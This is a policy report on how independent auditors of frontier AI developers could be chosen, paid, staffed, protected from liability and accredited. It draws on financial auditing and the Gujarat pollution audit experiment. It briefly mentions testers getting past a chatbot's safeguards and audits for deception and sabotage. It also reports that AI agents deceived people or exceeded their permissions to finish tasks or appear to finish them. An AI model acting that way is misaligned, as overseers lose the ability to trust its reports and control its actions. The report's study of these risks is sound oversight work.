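The study's main result suggests that auditors aren't always lenient towards clients they depend on. Reynolds and Francis looked at 2,439 companies that had made losses or were using up cash. Auditors had warned that 224 of them might not survive another year. The more important a company was to its auditor's local office, the more likely it was to receive this warning. Important clients also seemed to have less freedom to adjust their reported earnings.

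Reynolds and Francis think auditors were protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits. They calculate that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of a company the size of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. AI auditors may not feel the same pressure, because a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years, or ever, whereas a bankruptcy soon shows that an accountant should have given a warning. The study also came at a convenient time for the profession. Jere Francis, whose professorship was named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission while the regulator was considering a ban on auditors selling consulting services to their audit clients.

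### Arthur Andersen and the credit rating agencies

The Enron scandal broke the following year. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the Big Five, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it had a strong incentive to be careful. Yet Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write in *Making environmental audits honest* that the auditors "turned a blind eye" to dubious accounting. Andersen then lost its other clients and collapsed. DeAngelo's argument relies on the threat of this punishment, but the threat wasn't enough to deter the firm. The people handling an account may care more about that client than about the whole firm, or may badly underestimate the chance of exposure.

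Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued bonds and other investments paid the agencies to rate those investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that turned out to be very poor. Duflo and colleagues summarise a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of debt. The agency's monitoring team made more accurate judgements than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings, which suggests that the agency had the expertise to do better.

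Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which is fairly direct evidence that who pays affects the ratings.

Reforms after both scandals left the basic arrangement in place. In 2002 the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency paid upfront keeps its fee even if it gives a low rating, but the issuer can still take its next job to another agency.

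### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Auditors visit in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

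The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could bar auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

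In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
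| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges make unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earn 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants just below the limit (at 75–100% of it), while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Many auditors had apparently made up readings that would pass without attracting attention.

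Under the ordinary system, the colleges found 56% of readings across all the pollutants within the limits, while the auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The new system reduced this gap by about 80%, to roughly five points.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant had not chosen them, so better auditors do not seem to explain the improvement.

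Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the ordinary system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system inflated the average effect, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

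The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. These plants probably responded most to honest audits because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

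Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each contributed. But the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts also probably need one another. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and do no extra work. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do a proper audit if the fee doesn't cover the cost.

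The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, although they did not count all of the plants' costs of cutting pollution. The board was persuaded and, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. India's national rules for environmental audits now also require random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). However, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

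### What may not transfer to AI

Pollution is easier to check than AI safety. Two teams can measure the same chemical at the same outlet with the same equipment, and a large difference suggests that one of them got it wrong. A second AI auditor could similarly repeat a set of hacking tests. But if two auditors disagree about whether managers take safety seriously, no measurement can show which one is right. An accuracy bonus would be hard to calculate for such judgements, and might encourage auditors to concentrate on whatever is easiest to score.

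Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms doing standard work, and more firms wanted to join the experiment than it could use. Frontier AI has only a handful of auditors, with different specialities, so a random draw could send experts in AI deception to examine defences against biological weapons. Drawing only from suitably qualified teams would avoid this, but some specialities may have only one such team.

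An auditor in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, while METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. A replacement team would have to learn much of the same material. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

The effects on AI companies could also be smaller. The ordinary audit system in Gujarat was largely corrupt, so it had much room to improve, whereas METR has published findings that AI companies would probably have preferred to avoid. The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the board could shut them down. An honest report on an AI developer may change little if nobody penalises the company for a bad result.

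The result most likely to apply to AI audits is that the same auditors behaved differently when their incentives changed. Certification, rotation and the threat of being barred had not kept them honest while the plants chose and paid them, so relying on those safeguards alone for AI audits would be a considerable risk.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Paying an auditor and choosing one are separate decisions, and a reform that changes only how auditors are paid may achieve little. If every developer paid into a common fund but picked its own auditor, lenient auditors would still win more work.

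| Model | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | The developer | The developer |
| Regulator-assigned auditor | A regulator, by lottery or according to expertise | Often the developer, at a fee the regulator sets |
| Industry levy | Depends on the design | All developers, through a common fund |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums |
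| Downstream buyers | The buyers, separately or as a group | The buyers |
| Philanthropy | The donor or the auditor | The donor |
| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers, sometimes with industry fees |

**Regulator-assigned auditors** come closest to the Gujarat system. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of private firms from which an authority appoints auditors according to their expertise. Companies can then no longer shop for a lenient auditor, but they also can't drop a slow or incompetent one, so the regulator has to check the quality of the work. The regulator should also set the fee, because an assigned auditor could otherwise demand a large sum from a company that can't go elsewhere and fears a bad report. The main weakness is the system's dependence on the regulator, which may know too little to match auditors with companies or be too close to the industry.

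**An industry levy** spreads the cost and makes it harder for one company to punish an auditor by withholding money. The levy could be small. Ten AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each would cost $10 million, or 0.1% of revenue for companies that together earned $10 billion. But companies can still press for lower payments after a critical report, and the biggest contributors may come to dominate the body that manages the fund. If payments depend only on revenue, careful developers also help pay for the longer audits that careless ones need.

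**Insurers** lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. Their view warrants some caution because two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that Fortune lists among AVERI's donors. But an insurer has a stake only in the losses it would have to cover. If a policy covers up to $100 million, a disaster that does $10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $100 million. The insurer therefore has little financial reason to investigate the worst risks, which are the main reason for auditing frontier developers.

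**Downstream buyers**, such as hospitals and banks, want to know whether a model will work for them. If 1,000 hospitals split the cost of a $300,000 audit, each would pay only $300. But each would rather let the others pay and then read the report, and few could afford the audit alone. A single buyer also has little power to make a developer open its records. Even a well-organised group would mainly want to know about mistakes that affect its members, and might not pay to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

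**Philanthropy** already pays for much of the field. Grants let an auditor turn down a company's money, as METR did with Anthropic, and study questions that no customer would pay for. But the sums are modest. Fortune reports that AVERI, which promotes audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Donors can lose interest or have strong views about AI, and an auditor might be reluctant to disappoint them. A grant also doesn't give an auditor any right to enter a company.

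**Public institutes** don't need to win clients, and they can handle state secrets that private auditors may not see. Stein and colleagues recommend that they take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and that private auditors do more of the governance and security work. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, which shows that a government can pay for serious testing. But public bodies can be slower and less flexible than private firms, and ministers can cut their budgets. A government also has a conflict of interest if it wants its own country's AI companies to succeed or uses their models in its armed forces.

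Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these models, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment. Combining models could cover some of the gaps. For example, a levy could pay for the audits while a public body chose the auditors from a qualified pool for several years at a time. Developers would then have no control over the auditors' pay or selection, but they would still control access unless the law gave auditors a right to it.

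### Shares, consulting and changing jobs

An independent auditing organisation may still employ people with a financial stake in the company they audit. Someone who holds $500,000 of shares in a developer could lose more from a damaging report than they earn in a year. But many people qualified to audit frontier AI have worked for its developers and received shares. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all would leave too few auditors. They propose that lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team should disclose theirs.

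Requiring auditors to sell their shares may not work, because former employees of a private company can find it hard to sell at short notice. Indirect holdings are also difficult to avoid, since an auditor with an ordinary pension may own a fund that invests in Google or Meta. A small stake in a broad fund is unlikely to influence anyone, so a sensible rule would limit such investments instead of banning them.

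If an auditor consults on the design of a company's safeguards, it will later have to judge its own work. Consulting also makes the auditor more dependent on the client's money. Suppose an audit firm earns $600,000 from auditing a developer and $6 million from other clients, so the developer provides about 9% of its income. If the firm also sells the developer $3 million of consulting, the share rises to 37.5%. A fee cap should therefore count everything a client pays. The safest rule is to ban consulting for audit clients but allow it for other companies, since income from those companies would make the auditor less dependent on each developer it audits.

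Cooling-off periods need to apply to moves in both directions between a developer and its auditor. A former employee of the developer may have to assess decisions they helped make or criticise friends, and an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at the developer has a reason not to offend it. A long wait is a serious drawback in a field with so few experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent former employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors, without leading the audit.

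A lead auditor could abuse this exception by lending their name to a subcontractor's work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings would make this riskier for them, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that personal signatures improve results. They also favour a public register of auditors' financial interests and past employers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, already requires disclosure of conflicts of interest in its first standard. Disclosure lets readers decide how much to trust a favourable report from someone who used to work for the company, though the conflict remains.

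## Finding enough qualified auditors

Strict rules on auditors' shareholdings, consulting and job changes help only if enough qualified people remain to do the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably a few hundred people worked full time on assessing frontier AI, including those at government institutes. That is roughly enough to audit the leading developers once a year in reasonable depth, but too few to keep a large team at each developer all year.

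### Who could do the work

The estimate is based on public information about the main organisations. It puts METR at 21–50 staff, Apollo Research at 15–20 and the UK's AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff.

Apollo Research has grown well beyond that range and now lists about 36 staff, 27 of them technical. Not all of the added staff are auditors, since some are building software that monitors AI coding agents, a product Apollo plans to sell. Apollo Research (2026) explained in January that it would be hard to meet demand for its evaluations at scale as a nonprofit. It therefore became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and raised money from investors.

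| Organisation | Staff | Main funding | Limits on its audit capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy | Donations | Staff also do general research on measuring AI |
| Apollo Research | About 36, of whom 27 are technical | Investors and some philanthropy | Some staff build a commercial product |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly 100, or more than 100 technical staff alone | £360 million of government backing | No regulatory power; little information on how companies train models |
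| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Budget for at most about 43 technical staff | About $15 million in 2026 | Doubts about whether it may publish its findings |

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, gives UK AISI roughly 100 employees in total, while the institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. By either count, it is one of the largest teams in the field, and a capable one. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its testers recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But its researchers don't learn how the companies train their models, so they can currently do only part of an audit.

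CAISI, the American counterpart, is much smaller. Congress allocated it $10 million for 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress that ARI (2026) published. IFP, a think tank, puts the total at $15 million by adding $5 million, this year's half of a government loan. It estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing, contractors or support staff, so the real number must be lower.

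*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration wants to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, though in June this was still a request to Congress. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. Representative Jay Obernolte puts the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But more money would not necessarily give the public more assurance. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. If those reports are right, CAISI's staff may still help the government and the companies, but nobody else can rely on their work.

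Accounting firms, consultancies and testing companies have far more people. Anthropic already works with Accenture, and some developers hire outside firms for conventional security audits. Brundage and colleagues describe the market for those audits as mature, but they find much less outside expertise in security problems specific to AI, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or defending the model against inputs designed to mislead it.

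Two estimates of the number of "AI auditors" can differ enormously and both be correct, because they count different people. A count of the whole AI assurance industry would include people who test hiring software, certify management systems or advise banks on their AI policies. Brundage and colleagues count only people who specialise in frontier AI. The wider count is useful to an employer who needs a bias audit, but it is little help in estimating how many people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A government that confused the two counts could easily require more frontier audits than the available specialists could carry out.

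### The skills an audit team needs

The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role at the developer, because any role the auditors lack expertise in will go unexamined.

A team of ten for a frontier developer might include:

- a lead auditor, who decides what the evidence shows and takes responsibility for the report
- two engineers to build and run tests
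- a researcher who studies models' internal workings
- a specialist in how models deceive or evade control
- a biologist who understands weapons risks
- two security experts, one for ordinary networks and one for attacks on AI systems
- an analyst who can trace how the company uses its computing power
- an interviewer who knows how organisations make decisions and hide mistakes.

This team has only one person for most subjects, so nobody can check the biologist's judgement or take over if the biologist falls ill. It also leaves out several roles at the developer, such as the people who select training data. Chiodo's rule would require a larger team, although one experienced auditor can often cover several related roles. A stricter reading that required a specialist for every job at the company would make audits infeasible.

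These skills are also hard to combine. An engineer may find a serious fault in a model without realising that the company's release committee knew about it, while an interviewer may hear about the fault without grasping how serious it is. The lead auditor has to understand both kinds of work well enough to connect the findings, and probably few people have had the chance to learn how.

### Pay and conflicts of interest

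AI companies also want to hire the people qualified to be auditors, and can pay them far more. According to The Star, staff at the British institute below senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. IFP's cost estimate for CAISI assumes a salary of $195,200, and IFP says senior researchers would need more than the usual government maximum.

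An audit firm could try to match AI companies' pay, but its clients would have to cover the cost. An audit that takes ten people four months requires about 3.3 person-years of labour, which costs about $1.3 million at $400,000 a year per specialist and $6.7 million at $2 million a year. Audit organisations therefore depend heavily on people who accept lower pay because they believe in the work, and nobody knows how many more such people there are.

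Conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further, since many qualified people hold shares in the developers. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, a decision he called "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion. At that value, a $100,000 stake from early 2023 would have grown to $22.5 million, ignoring the effect of new shares. The field needs hundreds of people, and some may not be willing to make the same sacrifice.

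### How many auditors would be enough?

If eight developers each have one audit a year, and each audit takes ten people four months, the audits require 320 person-months of work (8 × 10 × 4), or about 27 people working full time for a year. Few auditors can work on audits full time, because they also have to develop tests, train colleagues and take holidays. If they spend half their time on audits, the field needs about 53 auditors.

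The rows of the table differ in the depth and frequency of the work. The first two use the actual staffing of METR's autumn study at Anthropic and Apollo's project at OpenAI. The last two are guesses at the teams that AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits might need.

| Yearly work at each of eight developers | Person-months per developer | Full-time posts in total | Posts if staff spend half their time on audits |
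|---|---|---|---|
| A study like METR's | 6.3 | 4 | 8 |
| A project like Apollo's | 24 | 16 | 32 |
| One audit by ten people for four months | 40 | 27 | 53 |
| Two such audits | 80 | 53 | 107 |
| A team of 25 all year | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| Two independent teams of 25 all year | 600 | 400 | 800 |

The existing field could manage one audit a year at each developer, though not comfortably. METR and Apollo list 52 technical staff between them, one short of the 53 needed in the third row, and Transluce, SecureBio and other specialists could share the work. Year-round teams of 25 would need roughly everyone in the field, including government staff with other duties, and two teams at each developer would need far more people than the field has. Brundage and colleagues similarly think the field could probably cover the lower assurance levels widely by drawing on new talent, but could not immediately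 meet demand from every developer for the highest.

If an audit requirement covered 20 developers instead of eight, one yearly audit at each would take 67 full-time posts, or 133 at half time. Most of the additional developers would probably be smaller and might need smaller audit teams.

Auditors can be in short supply for part of the year even if there are enough on average. If all eight developers want their audits in the same four months, they need 80 people at once, even though the work averages out to only 27 posts over the year. The White House pledges could cause such a rush, because six companies have promised to hire an auditor by the same date. At ten people per company, they would need 60. Staggering the audits over the year would avoid the problem at almost no cost.

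Particular skills are also in short supply. If each audit needs two experts in biological weapons, eight simultaneous audits need 16, and a surplus of software engineers wouldn't fill the gap. A regulator estimating capacity should count each speciality separately and exclude anyone whose shares or recent employment would bar them from most of the work.

When time is short, auditors may do much less for each client, which can make the field appear to have enough capacity. In September, Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage over three days, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. If six people had taken part, that would have been 18 working days, compared with roughly 500 for Apollo's later project inside OpenAI. A short test can still catch an obvious problem before release.

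### Auditors' liability

Even an auditor with enough staff may turn down a client for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. Auditors charge for the work involved but could be sued for the damage that an AI system causes or the fall in a developer's share price. Suppose a small firm charges $500,000 and sees a 1% chance of a $100 million claim. The expected claim is $1 million, twice the fee. Company law may limit the firm's loss to its own assets, but the firm would still be risking its survival for one contract. Even a groundless claim could cost more to fight than the firm earned from the audit.

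Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore decline the riskiest systems, which most need independent auditing. The work could then fall to firms with few assets and little reputation to lose. A large accounting firm could survive a bigger claim, but it also has more money for claimants to pursue.

An auditor's contract with a developer can limit the auditor's liability. Northeastern University's agreement with pymetrics, for example, capped the university's liability at its fee. But such a contract doesn't normally bind anyone else, including a hospital that relied on a favourable report or a patient whom the model harmed.

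There is a good case for protecting auditors from developers that sue over honest criticism. A developer with billions of dollars could use a weak lawsuit to punish an auditor and frighten others. The case for protecting auditors from lawsuits by anyone else is much weaker. Reynolds and Francis thought that fear of lawsuits helped keep accountants strict with important clients. An auditor who could never be sued would have less reason to look hard for faults. Brundage and colleagues also warn that neither the developer nor the auditor may be liable for harm that an audit should have prevented.

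The limited safe harbour proposed for outside researchers would also cover auditors, and a court could check afterwards whether they had followed established good practice. This requires agreement about what good practice is, but frontier auditing has few detailed standards so far. Careful auditors would still face legal risk if the rule were vague, and a simple checklist could protect anyone who completed every item, even if they did the work carelessly.

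It may be better to treat the two kinds of claim differently. A developer that sues over a critical report could have to show that the auditor knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. People harmed after a favourable report could still sue the auditor for ordinary carelessness, but only up to a fixed multiple of the audit fee, with the developer liable for the rest. If the limit were ten times the fee, an auditor charging $500,000 would need insurance for $5 million instead of an unlimited amount. These rules might make auditors slightly too harsh, because criticism would carry less legal risk than approval. That bias seems acceptable because auditors depend heavily on developers for future work, which encourages leniency.

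### Ways to expand the supply

**Training** is the most direct remedy, but it initially takes experienced people away from audits. If 50 auditors each spend a fifth of their time teaching one newcomer, the field loses ten people's work during the first year and gains up to 50 new auditors afterwards. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR recruited researchers from leading doctoral programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of the contractors who had built its software. Contractors make good recruits because they already know the tools and METR has seen their work.

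Funding for training would do much to relieve the shortage. At IFP's $350,000 per post, the 53 auditors needed for one audit a year at eight developers would cost about $19 million, which is more than CAISI's budget but small compared with the revenue of the audited companies. Experience would take longer to build, because a new recruit may need to take part in several audits before leading one, and there have been few audits to learn from.

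**Consortia** combine a large firm with small specialist ones. The large firm can manage the contract, review governance and examine ordinary network security, while the specialists test the models. If large firms supply four members of each ten-person team, the eight yearly audits require 16 full-time staff from the specialist field instead of 27. This is probably the fastest way to increase capacity, because the large firms already have the staff.

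But a consortium doesn't create any new experts in AI deception, and each firm may assume that another has checked something important. Making one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit reduces that risk. Brundage and colleagues also suggest "flow-down" agreements, which bind subcontractors to the lead auditor's duties, such as confidentiality. The lead auditor still needs to understand the specialists' work, because a large firm that only puts its name on their findings adds cost without much assurance.

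**Academic secondments** would bring researchers into audit teams for a few weeks or months. Universities have many people with the right technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest giving professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students extra training for the work. Some would welcome the income and experience. But one hundred academics working for one month a year would add the equivalent of only about eight full-time posts, and each academic would need security checks and time to learn the company's systems. Secondments are more useful for supplying missing expertise, such as biology, than for staffing whole audits.

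Academics have conflicts of interest of their own. A graduate student may hope to work for the developer after finishing a doctorate, and a professor may rely on it for research funding. Academics also build their careers by publishing, which is hard to reconcile with confidentiality. An agreement could let them publish new testing methods while keeping the developer's information secret.

**AI-assisted auditing** could bring the largest gain, but that gain is also the least certain. METR found that in early 2026 AI agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. Building tests and searching for security flaws often meet that condition. If this kind of work took up half of an audit and AI halved the time it needed, the staff required for eight audits a year would fall by a quarter, from 27 posts to 20. Larger savings would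 require AI to take over interviews and judgements as well.

METR also found that those agents were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary, both of which matter when a company may be hiding something. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. When agents faced hard tasks, they also routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. An agent that can't find a fault might therefore claim to have searched thoroughly when it hadn't. Auditors can plant known faults and check whether the agent finds them, but this takes some of the time that AI was supposed to save. They should also avoid relying on a developer's own model to audit that developer.

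Auditors can save some staff time without new people or technology. METR has publicly released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Shared tools mean that each new auditor doesn't have to build its own. METR also argues for assessing a whole company periodically instead of writing a separate risk assessment for each model release. One broad assessment a year may take less staff time than six separate ones, and it can include models that the company never releases. Auditors would still need to check major changes between assessments.

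### The risks of guaranteed demand

A legal requirement would give auditors a reason to hire, since they could expect steady work, but it would also guarantee customers for poor auditors. Suppose a law creates 800 person-months of work when qualified auditors can supply only 400. Those qualified auditors could turn away half the companies or spend half the necessary time on each. If they spent half the time, every company would get its report and appear to comply, so outsiders might not notice the shortage. New firms with little expertise could also enter the market and offer quick, cheap audits to companies that only want to meet the requirement.

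Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has a reason to train auditors if demand for audits is too low, but that too much demand encourages auditors to "churn out" poor work. They recommend public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how good the audits are. Legislators could then expand audit requirements as capacity grows, perhaps starting with one yearly audit at the most advanced developers before adding more companies or continuous oversight.

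Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. This means they don't have to hire an incompetent one just to comply, but it also rewards a company for not looking very hard. A stricter version could require the company to show whom it approached, what fee and access it offered, and why each assessor declined. If several qualified assessors declined because the fee was too low or the access too narrow, the company would have to improve its offer before it could claim that nobody was available.

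## Accrediting auditors and inspecting their work

A law can require companies to hire a qualified auditor, but someone then has to decide which auditors are qualified. In AI, hardly anyone does this yet. People can already earn certificates in AI assurance, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found the quality of these certificates hard to judge. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, had not accredited any of the organisations that issued them.

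### The chain of trust

Older industries deal with this problem through a chain of organisations. A written standard sets out what to check, and an auditor or certifier applies it to a company. An accreditor makes sure the certifier is competent and impartial, and a public authority backs the accreditor. A hospital buying AI software can then rely on a certificate without investigating the certifier, if it trusts the accreditor and the public authority.

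A chain of this kind already operates for the management systems through which organisations control their AI. In Britain, the certification company BSI checks companies against the international standard for these systems, ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS accredits BSI, and the government backs UKAS. BSI's customer page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, describes BSI as the first certifier that UKAS accredited for this work. UKAS began with a small group of certifiers and had 12 more applications in progress by September 2025.

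Certifiers have to follow a standard too. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditors can also use it to assess certifiers, according to ISO (2025). ISO's contents list for the standard includes conflicts of interest, staff expertise, follow-up checks and the suspension of certificates. Fourteen of the document's 31 pages deal with how long an audit should take. That emphasis makes sense because certifiers that compete on price would otherwise be tempted to cut their visits short.

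BSI sells copies of the standard, training, a pre-certification assessment and the certificate, so a company that fails its audit may be a customer for several other services. Under the rules on conflicts of interest, an accreditor has to check that this doesn't affect the certifier's decisions. But it can't repeat every audit, so a certifier with good procedures on paper could still do careless work for a particular client.

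### What a certificate leaves out

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly shows that an organisation manages its AI in an orderly way. Suppose a developer's procedures require staff to test each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and a manager to approve the results. The certifier can confirm that staff ran the test and the manager signed the form. But if the test was too weak to detect this ability, a dangerous model could pass it and the company would still have followed its procedures. The certifier would notice only if its team knew enough about cyberattacks to question the test.

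The certificate may also cover just part of a company. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says the certified "organisation" can be a single department, so a developer could certify the team that runs its customer-service chatbot and leave out the laboratory that trains its most capable models. Anyone relying on a certificate should first read its scope, then check who accredited the certifier.

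The certificate also does not prove legal compliance. BSI tells customers that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation". Someone auditing a frontier developer might still use the certifier's findings as a starting point for reviewing governance, leaving more time to test the models.

### Registering, certifying, accrediting and licensing

The four main ways to vouch for auditors differ in how much the auditors are checked and in what happens to those who aren't vouched for.

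| Method | What someone checks | Auditors who go without |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, as in California | The auditor discloses its procedures and accepts rules of conduct, but takes no entry test | May not sell the audits that the law covers |
| Certification | A person's skills, or a particular audit method | Can usually still work, but may lose customers |
| Accreditation | An organisation's competence and impartiality in a particular kind of work | Can usually still work, unless a law or customer requires accreditation |
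| Licensing | Whether the auditor meets conditions set by a public body | May not do the work |

Governments use these names differently. In the UK roadmap, professional registration means an authority has assessed someone's skills and experience against a standard. California bans unregistered firms from some work, as a licensing system would, but it registers firms without any such assessment.

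A strict entry test would keep out poor auditors but could also worsen the shortage of auditors. A test modelled on accounting qualifications might exclude many of the people at METR and Apollo Research who know how to test frontier models. A test of technical knowledge alone, however, could let in people who have never judged whether a company's records support its claims.

Whether approval applies to a person or to a firm also matters when staff leave. A certified biologist who changes firms keeps the certificate, but the old firm could keep its accreditation until the next check even if none of its remaining staff understood biological weapons. A regulator that relies on accreditation should therefore require firms to report the loss of key staff.

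### Why Britain started with individuals

The UK government considered certifying audit methods, accrediting firms, and certifying or registering individual professionals. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too young for the other two.

Certifying a method, such as a procedure for testing for bias, would make different firms' audits more consistent, but it can be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off. AI audits are also often tailored to the client and combine several methods. The roadmap warns that certificates could suggest a consensus on best practice that doesn't exist, and make it harder for firms to update their methods.

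A more basic problem is that accreditors need standards against which to judge a firm's work, and the UK government found that those for AI were limited in number and scope. UKAS could start with the management-system standard because it was an exception.

Professional certification would let firms show that their staff have suitable skills, and give newcomers a recognised way into the field. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no clear route into AI auditing and a heavy reliance on in-house training. Skills also tend to outlast particular testing methods, because someone who knows how to question weak evidence can still do so when the models change.

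Even so, the government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. It asked a group of experts to start with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need and a list of the information they require from companies. It suggested certifying auditing first because it is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

That group began work in June 2026, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the members include BSI, UKAS, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the National Physical Laboratory. Their initial term is one year. Several members know the field well but also have a stake in the outcome. BCS had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals, and BSI sells certification.

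The main weakness of accrediting individuals first is that they work for firms. An auditor whose employer wants to please a client may need the job more than the certificate. A code of ethics would help the auditor resist that pressure if breaking it meant losing the right to practise, but a voluntary code has no such penalty.

### California's registry of auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates auditors who do certain work, and SB 813 lets the state recognise some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law requires any company to have an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

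The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", defined as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition probably covers an audit of whether a frontier developer follows its published safety framework, because California law requires such developers to have a framework and comply with it. It probably doesn't cover a test of a model's hacking skills for a private buyer.

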